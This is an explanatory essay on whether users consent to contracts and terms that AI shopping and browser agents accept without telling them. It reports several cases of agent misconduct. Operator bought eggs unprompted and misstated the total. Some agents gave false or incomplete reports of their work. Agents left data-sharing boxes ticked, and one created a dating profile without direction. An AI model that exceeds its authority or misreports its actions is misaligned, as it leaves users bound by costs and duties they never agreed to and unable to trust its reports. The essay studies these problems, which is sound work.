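# Can a user consent to commitments an AI agent makes without telling them?

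## How an AI agent comes to commit its user without saying so

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying, booking or sending messages, rather than only answering questions. The person an agent acts for is called the principal, a term from the law governing brokers, estate agents and others who deal on someone else's behalf. A commitment is an act toward someone else that leaves the principal with a duty, a cost or a lost right. Human agents have long made commitments for their principals. AI agents now make them for ordinary consumers, who may have typed one short instruction and turned to something else.

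Purchases are the clearest example of such commitments. *Your AI can shop for you*, an October 2026 report by the Utah broadcaster KSL, describes an Amazon tool that watches a product's price and buys the product once the price drops low enough. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an overview of shopping agents by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US policy group, lists checkout features that OpenAI and Perplexity have added to their chatbots. Cancelling a subscription is also a commitment, since the user gives up the service and perhaps a price no longer on offer. *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice*, a 2026 article on the payments news site PYMNTS, reports that consumer agents are getting access to inboxes, browsers and payment accounts, and can already cancel unused subscriptions.

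Other commitments involve no payment. An agent that clicks "I agree" may give up the user's right to sue. Accepting a website's cookies permits tracking, and writing to a landlord that the user "will take the flat from the first of the month" makes a promise that the user must then keep or break. Unlike purchases, these commitments don't show up on a card statement, so the user depends almost wholly on the agent to report them.

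### A broadband contract

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Get me home broadband for about $40 a month." The agent compares providers and orders a $40 plan. In placing the order, it signs a 12-month contract with a $150 exit fee and accepts an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. It also leaves an optional box ticked that lets the provider use the user's data for marketing. Then it tells the user, "Your broadband is set up at $40 a month."

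That report is true, and the user got the price they asked for. But a user who moves out after three months will pay $120 for the service and $150 for leaving, or $90 for each month of broadband. The exit fee is a material fact, meaning one that could change whether a reasonable principal would accept the commitment. An unreported commitment is one an agent makes without telling the principal about it, or about a material part of it, before it takes effect. The contract is therefore an unreported commitment, even though the user knows it exists.

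The four terms entered the agreement in different ways. The provider may have offered the $40 rate only with the 12-month term and the exit fee. It probably included the arbitration clause in every plan. The marketing box was optional, and the user could have had the same broadband at the same price without it.

The broadband agent did not need to disobey the user at any step. The user stated a goal, and a goal leaves most contract terms open. The provider's order page had already set those terms in the provider's favour, and accepting them was the quickest way to finish the task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegation, observes that agents keep working toward a goal without the user's input at every intermediate step, which leaves fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect. It also has a category for agents that cross the boundary of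 what users understood they had delegated. The broadband agent is hard to place there, because the user never mentioned contract length and may not have thought about it.

An agent could ask its user before agreeing to anything, but a user who must answer a question about every clause might as well fill in the form. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), an evaluation of agents that act for consumers, accounts for this in its design. The user is not watching but can be asked, and an agent that asks about everything is useless.

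A real broadband search went partly the same way. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, to find a cheaper plan from the cable company Comcast. Operator reported a plan at $13 a month, but the page offered a plan for $13 less than the $68 Fowler was paying. Operator also didn't mention that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period until Fowler asked for the full price with taxes and fees, which it then gave correctly.

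### Three failures of telling

An agent can fail to tell its user about a commitment by never reporting it, by reporting it only in a log that nobody opens, or by reporting it too late for the user to stop it.

The broadband agent's silence about the marketing box belongs to the first kind, if no other record of the box reaches the user. It is unknown how often real agents leave such gaps when they report on contracts, but *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured similar gaps in reports on file reviews. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. So when an agent's final message contains no bad news, the user cannot take that as evidence that there is none.

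Sometimes an agent misreports what it did, which is worse than not reporting it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) attributed 679 of the failures that users had described online, or 10.3%, to agents giving a false account of what they had done. In one case an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, and the user later found that one of them had not changed.

In the second failure, the information exists and the user could in principle find it. Many agents keep a log of every page they opened and every button they pressed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared such logs with the agents' own summaries across 5,115 sessions of programming work. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median summary contained four claims. On average, a summary referred to 9.4% of the actions. As the study points out, a report that covered every action would be as long as the log, so leaving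 things out is not a fault in itself, but it matters which things are left out. Summaries were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change or remove the agent's work, so a reader could hardly use a thin summary as a warning sign.

The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that companies keep logs, both to let users see how an agent arrived at a purchase and to help the company show that the user authorised the agent to act. If the broadband agent files the full contract in an activity log and the user never looks, the user learns nothing from the log, but it may still help the company show authorisation.

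The third failure is reporting too late for the user to refuse. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests personal agents on tasks such as booking a flight or switching a phone plan. Its agents first book an option, which creates an order for review, and then confirm the order, which is binding. If the agent reports between those two steps, the user can still say no, but after the second step the user can only try to undo the deal. The benchmark also instructs agents to report the name, price and extras of what they bought. This rule is sensible, but a report that follows it could still omit a 12-month term and an exit fee.

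Agents sometimes tell users about a relevant fact only after acting. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gave agents requests, such as a cancellation, where a second record might also fit what the user had asked for. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through, when the user could do nothing with the information.

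Fowler's column contains the best-known case of this kind. Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery and walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, Fowler got an alert from a credit card app about a purchase. Without being asked to buy anything, Operator had bought eggs for $13.19 on the delivery service Instacart and added a tip, a priority fee, a delivery fee, service fees and a bag fee, for a total of $31.43. Fowler had logged in to the grocery sites so that the agent could search them, which also gave it access to the cards saved there. Operator reported the purchase in its own window only after making it, and gave the total as $19.68. The AI Incident Database's *Operator* page dates the purchase to 7 February 2025. OpenAI told The Washington Post that the agent had made a mistake, since its safeguards required the user's confirmation before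 any purchase. Fowler learned of the purchase from the card company, which would not send an alert about a marketing box or an arbitration clause.

All three failures concern what the principal knows. An agent can also fail the other party, by hiding that it is an AI or whom it acts for. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists that problem under "unclear agent role" and gives the example of chatbots on a Meta platform that posed as licensed therapists. Either kind of failure can occur without the other. For example, a broadband provider may know that software filled in its form even though the customer knows none of the terms.

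In a case from February 2026, an AI agent acted on a dating site without its user's knowledge. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, had signed up for OpenClaw, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, because he wanted an assistant. According to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), the agent created a profile for him, without his direction, on MoltMatch, a site where AI agents flirt on behalf of people, "sometimes without their knowledge" (Taipei Times, 2026). Luo said that he was looking for love but that the profile did not show who he was. The profile is a borderline commitment, since it obliges nobody to pay or to turn up, but it made statements to strangers in his name and invited them to respond.

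### The agent that subscribed and shared data

A controlled study includes a case much like the ticked box in the broadband example. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined how agents that click and type on websites respond to dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, accepted the paper for 2026. The researchers built mock websites in the style of Amazon, Instagram and YouTube, each with one of 16 dark patterns. They gave every agent a task, fictional personal details and permission to stop if it got stuck.

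The researchers tested six agents. Four were general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) that controlled a browser through a separate framework. The other two, Operator and Anthropic's Claude computer-use agent, were commercial systems designed for such tasks. The researchers scored whether each agent avoided the dark pattern and whether its written reasoning showed that it had recognised it. They did not score what the agents told users afterwards.

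Several of the tasks were to subscribe to a content creator. On one subscription page, a box consenting to the use of personal information for advertising was already ticked. All four general models left it ticked, while the two commercial agents stopped and asked the user. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 both noticed the box but left it alone because it was already ticked. Another page had a box with deliberately confusing wording. GPT-4o concluded that the subscription required consent to personalised advertising and gave that consent without asking. On a further page, a line above the subscribe button made sharing data with the site's partners a condition of subscribing, and the four general models again went ahead.

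In each case the user had asked for a subscription without mentioning data. On some pages, a careful agent could have unticked a box without asking, since this would not have disadvantaged the user. Other pages made sharing data a condition of subscribing, so someone had to decide whether the subscription was worth it, and the agent could not infer the answer from the instruction. Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to the agents putting finishing the task first whenever protecting the user would have taken extra steps. Their evidence is the agents' written reasoning, which the researchers acknowledge may be a rationalisation after the fact.

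People do not do much better by themselves. In the second half of the study, 22 participants each did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight, with the option to pause or skip. Working alone, a third of participants avoided the ticked box and a quarter avoided the page with the data-sharing condition. When they watched the agent, the figures were 80% and 50%. These numbers are rough because each condition had only about 11 people per dark pattern. *SusBench* (2025), which compared five agents with 29 people on altered websites, likewise found that both groups avoided dark patterns at comparable rates. So the broadband user might well have left the marketing box ticked too, although they would have had it on the screen in front of them.

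A larger experiment tested only permission to collect data. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports 24,120 trials in which six models met a cookie dialog that blocked a mock website. Without any instruction about privacy, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5% of the trials in which they answered the dialog. When told to deny all cookies, they accepted in 14.4%. When the dialog's boxes were already ticked, the rates were 98.7% without the instruction and 37.3% with it. Models varied widely. With the instruction, GPT-4o-mini still accepted 46.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 1.8%. All the models in both studies are now well behind current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to products on sale today. The reporting failures in the file-review experiment are more recent.

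### Bound, and consenting

Three months into the contract, the broadband user moves out and the provider asks for $150. Current practice leans toward making the user pay. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, compares an agent to a person to whom the user has given a credit card. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still regards the payment as authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Whether the user is legally bound depends on the rules of attribution, which determine when an automated system's act counts as the act of a particular person.

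Saito and colleagues point out that tracking systems often treat an agent's click as permission even if the consent behind it is legally invalid, so the user's data flows as though the user had agreed. Similarly, a company can bill a customer under a contract whether or not the customer ever accepted the terms in any fuller sense. The broadband user asked for a connection at about $40 a month and received one, but had not heard of the exit fee, the arbitration clause or the marketing permission. Is the user bound by those terms, and did the user consent to them?

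## Whether consent can cover acts one never hears about

Consent changes what one person may do to another. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) summarises the standard account, on which to consent is to give permission or to waive a right. A patient who agrees to an operation permits a surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise be an assault. A person who agrees to a contract also takes on a new duty. The broadband order gave the provider permission to use the customer's data for marketing, and it gave the customer a duty to pay $150 for leaving early.

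Valid consent has four usual conditions. The person must have the capacity to decide, which an unconscious patient lacks. They must agree voluntarily, which a threat normally prevents. They must have adequate information, and the act must fall within the scope of what they agreed to. The encyclopedia entry *The Scope of Consent* illustrates scope with a woman who lets someone into her home. Her consent does not allow anyone else to enter, or allow her guest to kiss her.

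Someone who types an instruction to an agent normally has capacity and acts voluntarily, so the conditions in doubt are information and scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes three legal standards for how much a doctor must tell a patient: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this particular patient would find pertinent given their own values. The definition of a material fact follows the reasonable-patient standard, but the individual standard can require more. If the broadband user's calendar shows a house move in three months, the exit fee matters far more to that user than to most, and an agent with access to the calendar could learn of the move.

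### The sceptical argument

The case against consent to unreported commitments needs only two premises:

1. A person consents to an act only if they know its material features.
2. The principal of an unreported commitment does not know at least one of its material features.

If both premises are true, the principal did not consent. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, although people sometimes know things that nobody told them. A user who has left the same provider before may already know about its exit fees. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a doctor need not explain a treatment's risks to a patient who specializes in that field.

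Good examples support Premise 1. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) quotes one from the legal theorist Joel Feinberg, about a person who mistakes arsenic for table salt and sprinkles it on scrambled eggs. That person chose to season their breakfast, not to eat poison. Similarly, on the dominant view in both law and philosophy, a doctor who lies about an operation's side effects has not obtained permission to perform it.

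Premise 1 is less convincing for people who deliberately leave matters to others. Suppose a man who is moving abroad signs a power of attorney, a document that authorises his daughter to act for him, so that she can sell his flat. She settles the price and the completion date, and he hears about the sale a week later. Neither she nor the buyer wronged him by completing the sale. The point of consent is to make acts permissible, and the obvious candidate for what permitted this one is his agreement when he signed the power of attorney. A sceptic can say that he consented only to his daughter's acting for him, and that the law then holds him to a sale he never consented to, but this doesn't explain what made the sale permissible. His agreement did have limits. As Rida (2025) explains in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, most civil law systems in Europe let a representative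 act only within the powers granted, so permission to sell the flat would not extend to the car.

Some patients don't want to hear about risks and would rather let the medical team decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports one defence of such requests, that being informed is a patient's right and not a duty, so the patient may give it up. Bioethicists are usually wary when a patient agrees in advance to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. A waiver that lasts only until the patient asks to hear more is easier to accept.

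Donors of blood or tissue can know even less about what they are consenting to. Since 2018, US federal regulations have allowed people who give blood in a medical trial to authorise its use in future trials without agreeing to each one. Those trials may not have been designed when the donor consents, so nobody can describe their material features to the donor.

The father, the patient and the donor all lack material facts, but they know they lack them and roughly what those facts concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar proposal, that patients who understand little of what doctors tell them still give valid consent if they know their understanding is poor and want the treatment anyway. Premise 1 should therefore read: a person consents to an act only if they know its material features or have knowingly left those features to someone else. With that change, the sceptical argument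 no longer rules out consent to every unreported commitment, but it still rules out consent when the user did not realise they had left the missing fact open.

### Agreeing to a class of acts

A user who tells an agent to renew any subscription that costs less than $10 a month has consented to a class of acts, so they don't need to hear about each renewal beforehand. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, use a similar idea to argue that websites should normally admit people's agents. A delegate needs no new entitlement, because the principal is using it to exercise one they already have. The broadband user was likewise already free to sign a contract, but that doesn't settle which contracts they left to the agent.

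Delegation of this kind can satisfy even a very strict principle of consent. In *The Axiom of Consent*, a paper on coordination among many agents, Farzulla (2026) proposes that "no entity should be bound by a commitment it did not authorize". The principle requires only authorisation, and a person can authorise a class of acts without knowing the individual acts. Farzulla also separates authorisation from control. Geoffrey Fowler's browser agent controlled a saved payment card when it bought the eggs, but Fowler had authorised only a search.

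An instruction to do something also covers the ordinary steps toward doing it. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text, asks whether someone who wants their brakes repaired must expressly authorise the mechanic to use a half-inch socket and turn it counterclockwise. They clearly do not. Typing the user's address into the broadband form is a similar step. Accepting the exit fee is harder to classify because, although it was also a step toward getting the plan, it left the user with a duty to a third party.

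The philosopher Onora O'Neill explains in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) why consenting to a task does not mean consenting to everything it involves. Consent, like belief and hope, is an attitude toward a proposition, so people consent to an act under a particular description. Even if A entails B, someone who consents to A without seeing the entailment may not have consented to B. Similarly, a person can consent to something without consenting to an effect they don't know about.

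O'Neill's example comes from Alder Hey, an English children's hospital that had kept organs from dead children. Some parents had consented to the removal of tissue and objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill holds that the parents were logically right. Defending the broadband agent in the same way would repeat the mistake of the hospital's defenders. The user wanted broadband, getting it meant accepting a contract, and the contract included an exit fee, but it does not follow that the user consented to the fee.

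This point does not rule out delegation. A user who permits an agent to renew any subscription under $10 has consented to the renewal of a $9 newspaper they had forgotten about, because they gave permission for the whole class and understood that it might contain things they had not thought of. This answer relies on the distinction in *The Scope of Consent* between what an act of consent permits and what the person had in mind. The Alder Hey parents, by contrast, did not regard their agreement about tissue as leaving the question of organs to the hospital.

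Philosophers disagree about what determines the scope of consent. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, asks whether people permit only the acts they intend to permit or whether conventions play a more central role. Both approaches lead to the same conclusion about the forgotten newspaper, but to different conclusions about the exit fee if such fees are normal in broadband contracts and this user has never heard of them.

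O'Neill does not conclude that people must approve every detail. Any description can be made longer, so wholly specific consent is impossible, and long forms encourage people to tick boxes without thinking. Manson and O'Neill (2007) also argue in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* that more specific consent is not always ethically better. For O'Neill, consent procedures should protect people from deception and coercion by giving them a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. O'Neill accepts that some consent cannot be withdrawn, such as consent to having an appendix removed once the surgery is done. The broadband user can withdraw, but only by paying $150. When withdrawing is expensive, more of the protection has to come from information given before the commitment.

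### Conduct and understanding

The contract theorist Randy Barnett argues in *Contract is Not Promise; Contract is Consent* (2011) that contracts bind people because they have shown, through words or conduct, that they intend to be legally bound. He calls this consent and distinguishes it from subjective assent, a person's inner agreement. He bases this account on the fact that one party, such as a broadband provider, cannot see what the other has in mind. If "yes" ordinarily means yes, a secret belief that it means no is generally irrelevant. Otherwise nobody could rely on an agreement, since the other side might later produce evidence of a private reservation.

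What people actually think still matters in Barnett's theory. A party cannot rely on the ordinary meaning of a customer's words if it knew the customer meant something else. Fraud and duress can also set consent aside. In *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002), Barnett defends standard forms as legitimate but accepts that courts may examine some of their terms more closely than the terms of other agreements.

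Barnett also discusses people who have good reason not to learn the background rules, since hiring a lawyer to explain them for a small purchase would cost more than the risk it removed. He wants courts to fill the gaps in such contracts with terms that an unsophisticated party would expect. A business that prefers a different term then has to write it into the contract, which alerts the customer, who can accept or refuse. This can fail when an agent handles the purchase. The provider puts the exit fee on its order page, but the agent processes the page and the person who should decide about the fee never sees it.

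Other theorists hold that consent requires the customer to understand the terms. Barnes, in *Form Contract Consent and the Doctrinal Ordinariness of Limited Awareness*, describes more than a century of objections to standard forms because consumers neither read nor understand the fine print. On this view, the broadband user did not consent to the exit fee. Clicking through the same page in person without reading it would not have been consent either, so using an agent makes no difference for a customer who never reads terms.

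Some philosophers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia take a position between these two. They hold that a patient's consent is valid if the patient had a fair opportunity to understand, even if they failed to. A customer who scrolls past the terms has such an opportunity. The broadband user had much less opportunity, because the agent opened the page and reported nothing to suggest there was anything to look up.

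Another dispute is whether consent must be expressed at all. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, argue that consent is a mental attitude that can exist without anyone hearing of it. They accept, however, that a person makes a promise only by communicating it. The broadband contract has terms of both kinds. On this view, a user who is privately willing to let the provider use their data might already have given permission. The exit fee is a duty to pay, which is much more like a promise, so private willingness would not be enough.

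Barnett and the critics of standard forms are concerned with dealings between customer and business. An agent adds a second relationship, between the user and the agent. The provider wants to know whether it can rely on a click made in the user's name, while the user wants to know whether the agent had permission to click. Barnett's emphasis on outward conduct can also be applied to the second relationship. It favours the user there, because the user's only outward conduct toward the agent was to ask for broadband at about $40 a month.

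### What lay people count as consent

Ordinary people seem to require less knowledge for consent than most philosophers do. Sommers gave American participants short stories in which someone agrees to a proposal only because of a lie, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how far the person had consented. In one story, a seller falsely tells buyers that a house has no termite problem. The average rating among 48 readers was 73. In another, a patient will have ankle surgery only if insurance pays, and the doctor lies that it will. The average among 97 readers was 67, and 35% gave the maximum score. Sommers then ran five stories, covering sex, surgery, police searches, research and contracts, with a nationally representative sample of 252 people. Most again saw consent in all five.

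To test whether participants meant only that the deceived person had said yes, Sommers compared deception with other ways of overriding someone's wishes. In a study of 101 people, a surgeon corrects a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for a different operation, knowing that she does not want the procedure if she must pay for it. Consent ratings averaged 8 when she had refused and 42 when she had agreed because the surgeon lied about her insurance. Participants also thought the lying surgeon deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes, rating it 5.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 6.2. In another study, of 111 people, consent ratings averaged 76 when a man got a woman to sleep with him by lying about being married, and 31 when he did so by threatening to reveal her secret.

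Participants did think some lies defeated consent. In one story from a study of 604 people, a man buys an item only to earn reward points toward a trip to Europe and plans to give the item to charity. The shop clerk lies either about which item he is ordering or about whether the purchase earns points. The man cares more about the points, but across this story and two others with the same structure, participants saw less consent when the lie was about the thing itself. Sommers concludes that people pay more attention to whether a lie changes the essential nature of the act than to how much the fact matters to the person deceived. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that this explanation needs a measure of what is essential that does not depend on ideas about consent.

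If people judge agents in the same way, many would say the broadband user consented to the whole contract, because the user got the broadband they wanted and the exit fee would look like a side issue. But Sommers did not test delegation. The deceived people in these stories all agreed to the proposal themselves, whereas the broadband user never agreed to the contract. Sommers also cautions that surveys of what people think do not establish what is morally right or what the law should be. Such surveys may still help predict how users behave. Sommers suggests that victims of deception may fail to complain because they believe they gave up their rights by agreeing, and a user who finds a $150 charge might pay it for the same reason.

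### "The user would have agreed"

Doctors treat unconscious patients in emergencies without asking them, and people often describe this as presumed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates two meanings of the phrase. It can mean that the patient has presumably consented, which is usually false because the patient has done nothing to express consent. It can also mean that the patient would presumably have consented if able to decide, which philosophers call hypothetical consent. This may well be true, and it helps explain why the doctor does nothing wrong, but it is a prediction about the patient rather than something the patient has done.

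The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical case in which highly reliable algorithms or language models predict which patients will be glad to have had a treatment they are now refusing. Even with such a prediction, a doctor who treated a competent patient by force would violate the requirement of consent. Similarly, an accurate prediction that a user would like a contract does not amount to the user's agreement.

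A prediction that the user would agree can still excuse an agent, but less often than it excuses an emergency doctor, because an agent can usually message its user and the doctor cannot ask the patient. The excuse is strongest when there is no time to ask, the user would lose a lot by waiting, and the commitment is small or easy to reverse. For example, an agent might reasonably hold a $40 broadband offer that expires at midnight while its user is asleep, if holding it is free. It also matters whose agreement the agent has predicted. The fact that most customers accept exit fees is weak evidence that a customer who is about to move would accept one.

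Later approval differs because the user actually does something. Suppose the broadband user reads the contract a week after the order and decides that it is fine. This is better than prior consent in one respect, since the user now knows about the exit fee. Hindsight can distort later approval, but wishful thinking and missing information can also distort prior consent.

Still, the user faces a different choice a week later. Before the order, they could have picked any plan or none. Now the connection is running, and refusing means the trouble and possible cost of cancelling it. Some people will then approve a contract they would have turned down at the start. By approving, the user can accept the duties from then on and drop any complaint against the agent, and the legal doctrine of ratification gives effect to something like this. But the agent still had no permission when it placed the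 order and was relying on the user being pleased.

### Hard cases

Suppose the user writes, "I need broadband by Friday. Do whatever it takes." Nobody means this literally, but it does tell the agent that speed matters more than the usual considerations, so the user has knowingly left some of the terms open. If the only plan available by Friday runs for 12 months, the user has only a weak complaint about its length. But the instruction covers only what the task requires, and getting broadband does not require a marketing permission that the agent could have declined. There is also an unstated limit to what the user would accept. O'Neill warns that very vague consent may fail to make an act legitimate, and a three-year contract with a $1,000 exit fee would be a reason for the agent to stop and ask, even with Friday approaching.

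A user who says "Don't tell me the details" resembles a patient who declines information, but asking the agent to say less does not allow it to agree to more. A user who says this about broadband at $40 a month still expects to pay about $40 a month. The agent also has to decide what counts as a detail, because the user cannot judge the importance of a fact they have not heard. The safer reading is that the user does not want to hear about things like the router model but does want to hear about a $150 liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the need for robust consent is greater when an intervention is riskier, has a larger impact or is in the hands of someone with a conflict of interest. A waiver should likewise cover less as the stakes rise. It also does not permit lies, so if the user later asks whether the contract has an exit fee, the agent must answer truthfully.

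In the third case, a user asks an agent only to compare broadband plans. The agent finds one at $30 a month with no minimum term and orders it, and the user is delighted. The user still did not consent to the order, because the agent's permission covered only a comparison and would have been the same if the plan had been bad. Permission cannot depend on how the user later feels about the result, or no agent could know beforehand what it was allowed to do. The user can keep the plan. They might also tell the agent to order good plans without asking in future, which would be a new permission.

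### The four terms of the broadband contract

The user asked for home broadband at about $40 a month, so they consented to a connection and to that price. Whether they consented to each of the other terms depends on whether they knowingly left it to the agent.

Of the agent's commitments, the 12-month term is the one the user's consent most plausibly covers. Many people know that broadband often comes with a minimum term. A user who knows this and mentions a price but no length has let the agent choose any length that is normal for such plans. A user who has never bought broadband may not have known that there was a length to choose. That user has still permitted the term if conventions determine the scope of consent, but not if intentions do.

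Consent to the exit fee is more doubtful, although the fee is in one way milder than the term. A user who moves out after three months would owe $360 if they had to pay for the remaining nine, so a $150 fee is cheaper. A user who knew they were leaving the length open probably also expected to pay something for leaving early. But they gave only one figure, about $40 a month, and the fee can raise the cost of a short stay far above that. Without some sign that the user expected a charge that large, the agent should not treat the fee as part of what they agreed to. The user could have consented in advance by telling the agent that they would accept a fee of up to $150 for leaving early.

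The user's instruction doesn't cover how to settle disputes, so any consent to the arbitration clause has to come from their general awareness that contracts contain fine print. A user who relies on that awareness has knowingly left something to the agent, but it is very vague and plausibly includes only the sort of terms they would expect to find. A user who has no idea that fine print can take away their access to a court has not left that decision to the agent. Even if every plan includes the clause, O'Neill's argument still applies: a person can agree to a purchase without agreeing to everything that comes with it.

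The case for consent is weakest for the marketing permission. The box was optional, so leaving it ticked did not help the agent do anything the user had asked for. Lack of time to ask the user was no excuse either, because the agent could have unticked the box. The provider received a form with the box ticked, which may look like consent to the provider on a theory like Barnett's. But the user consented only if they had privately decided to share the data and Alexander and colleagues are right that such a decision is enough.

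## When the law binds a user to an agent's act

To collect the $150 exit fee, the broadband provider needs a contract with the user, which requires some act of agreement on the user's side. The only act that might count is the agent's click. US lawyers have two ways of treating that click as the user's own. Statutes on electronic commerce treat software as a tool, like a pen or a fax machine. The older law of agency governs people who act for others, such as brokers and attorneys, and scholars borrow from it because AI agents, unlike pens, choose between contracts.

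### The agent as a tool

Under US law, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the common law that American courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one will act for the other and under the other's control. Software cannot give that kind of agreement. According to the official commentary, computer programs are instrumentalities, or tools, of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, its user faces the same legal consequences as with any other faulty tool, even if nobody foresaw the fault.

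The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute of 2000, rests on the same idea. The Act bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. An electronic agent is a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it at the time. The fact that software made the broadband contract is therefore not enough to invalidate it, but the Act does not define when an action is attributable, so other law must determine whether the software's click was the user's.

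*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) notes that 49 U.S. states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under § 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms, which is almost exactly the case of a commitment the agent never reported to its user. The comment on § 14 answers the objection that no human intended the deal by stating that the intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine."

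This was easier to apply to the machines of 1999. A company that programmed a computer to reorder paper whenever stock fell below 50 boxes had decided what to buy and when. A consumer, by contrast, uses an AI agent that someone else programmed. The company that trained the model knows nothing about this broadband plan, and the user typed only one line. That line expressed an intention to buy broadband at about $40 a month, but it is hard to find anyone on the user's side who intended to pay $150 for leaving early.

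The official comment on UETA's definition of an electronic agent mentions that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and it leaves courts free to read the definition accordingly. A wider definition would bring AI agents within the Act, but it would not supply the missing intention.

The statutes make the broadband order the user's order, but neither § 9 nor § 14 makes every term of a contract binding. Under § 9, the effect of an attributed record depends on the context in which it was created, and § 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. Section 10 also lets individuals undo certain errors.

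### Borrowing the idea of authority

Agency law uses the idea of authority to distinguish an agent that did what its user asked from one that did more. This distinction is hard to make if an AI agent is a tool, because a tool such as a hammer can break but cannot exceed its instructions.

Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has told or shown it, that the principal wants it to act. It is disputed whether language models have beliefs, but a court could ask what a sensible human assistant would have believed given the same instruction. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority* gives a version of the rule for international commerce, under which authority extends to all acts reasonably necessary for the principal's purpose unless there are clear signs that the principal meant to grant less.

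By that test, the broadband agent had authority to order the connection at $40. It probably also had authority to accept the 12-month term and a normal exit fee if no plan near that price came without them, and the arbitration clause if every provider used one. It had no authority to leave the marketing box ticked, because the plan did not depend on ticking it.

Authority therefore covers more than consent does. Consent to the exit fee was doubtful because the user may not have realised they were leaving open the possibility of such a charge. Actual authority depends on what a reasonable assistant would infer, so a user who has never heard of exit fees can still give an agent authority to accept one.

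Under the Restatement, an agent's authority also ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. Suppose the user signs a lease in another city the day after asking for broadband, and the confirmation arrives in an inbox that the agent can read. If the agent then places the order, its authority to accept a 12-month term may already have ended. A human assistant could plead that they had not seen the email, but that excuse is weaker for software marketed as reading all the user's email.

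Apparent authority protects the other party when it reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal did. A private instruction such as "never accept an exit fee" does not help the user if the provider could not have known of it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* explains that this rule helps commerce because sellers can trade without checking every agent's credentials.

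The doctrine fits browser agents poorly because it assumes the seller knows it is dealing with an agent. A seller that receives an order form with the user's name, address and card number will usually think the user filled it in. But the user gave the agent those details, and a court might treat that as the conduct the seller relied on. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes to reduce this guesswork by making each delegation of authority verifiable.

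### Approving a contract without knowing what is in it

If the agent had no authority, the user can still adopt the contract afterwards by ratifying it. Ratification gives the agent's act the effect it would have had if the user had authorised it from the start, but it requires much more knowledge from the user than authority does.

*Ratification*, a comparative paper by Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, describes how specific a principal's consent must be in different situations. A principal can give an agent general permission to act without approving each deal. If the agent deals with the principal in the agent's own interest, the principal's consent must at least identify the type of transaction. Ratification is among the more demanding forms of consent, because the principal must know all the material facts and approve a specific act.

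Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification does not bind principals who lacked knowledge of a material fact and were unaware that they lacked it. If they knew they were missing something and approved anyway, they took the risk. According to the official commentary, a court may infer that they took it if they knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, but they did not. The father who let his daughter sell his flat met a similar condition, since he knew what he had left for her to decide.

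The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model jury instruction for federal trials in the western US states, requires ratification to be "a conscious and affirmative decision" made with complete knowledge of all relevant events. Under the California Civil Code's *Section 2314*, a person can rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts.

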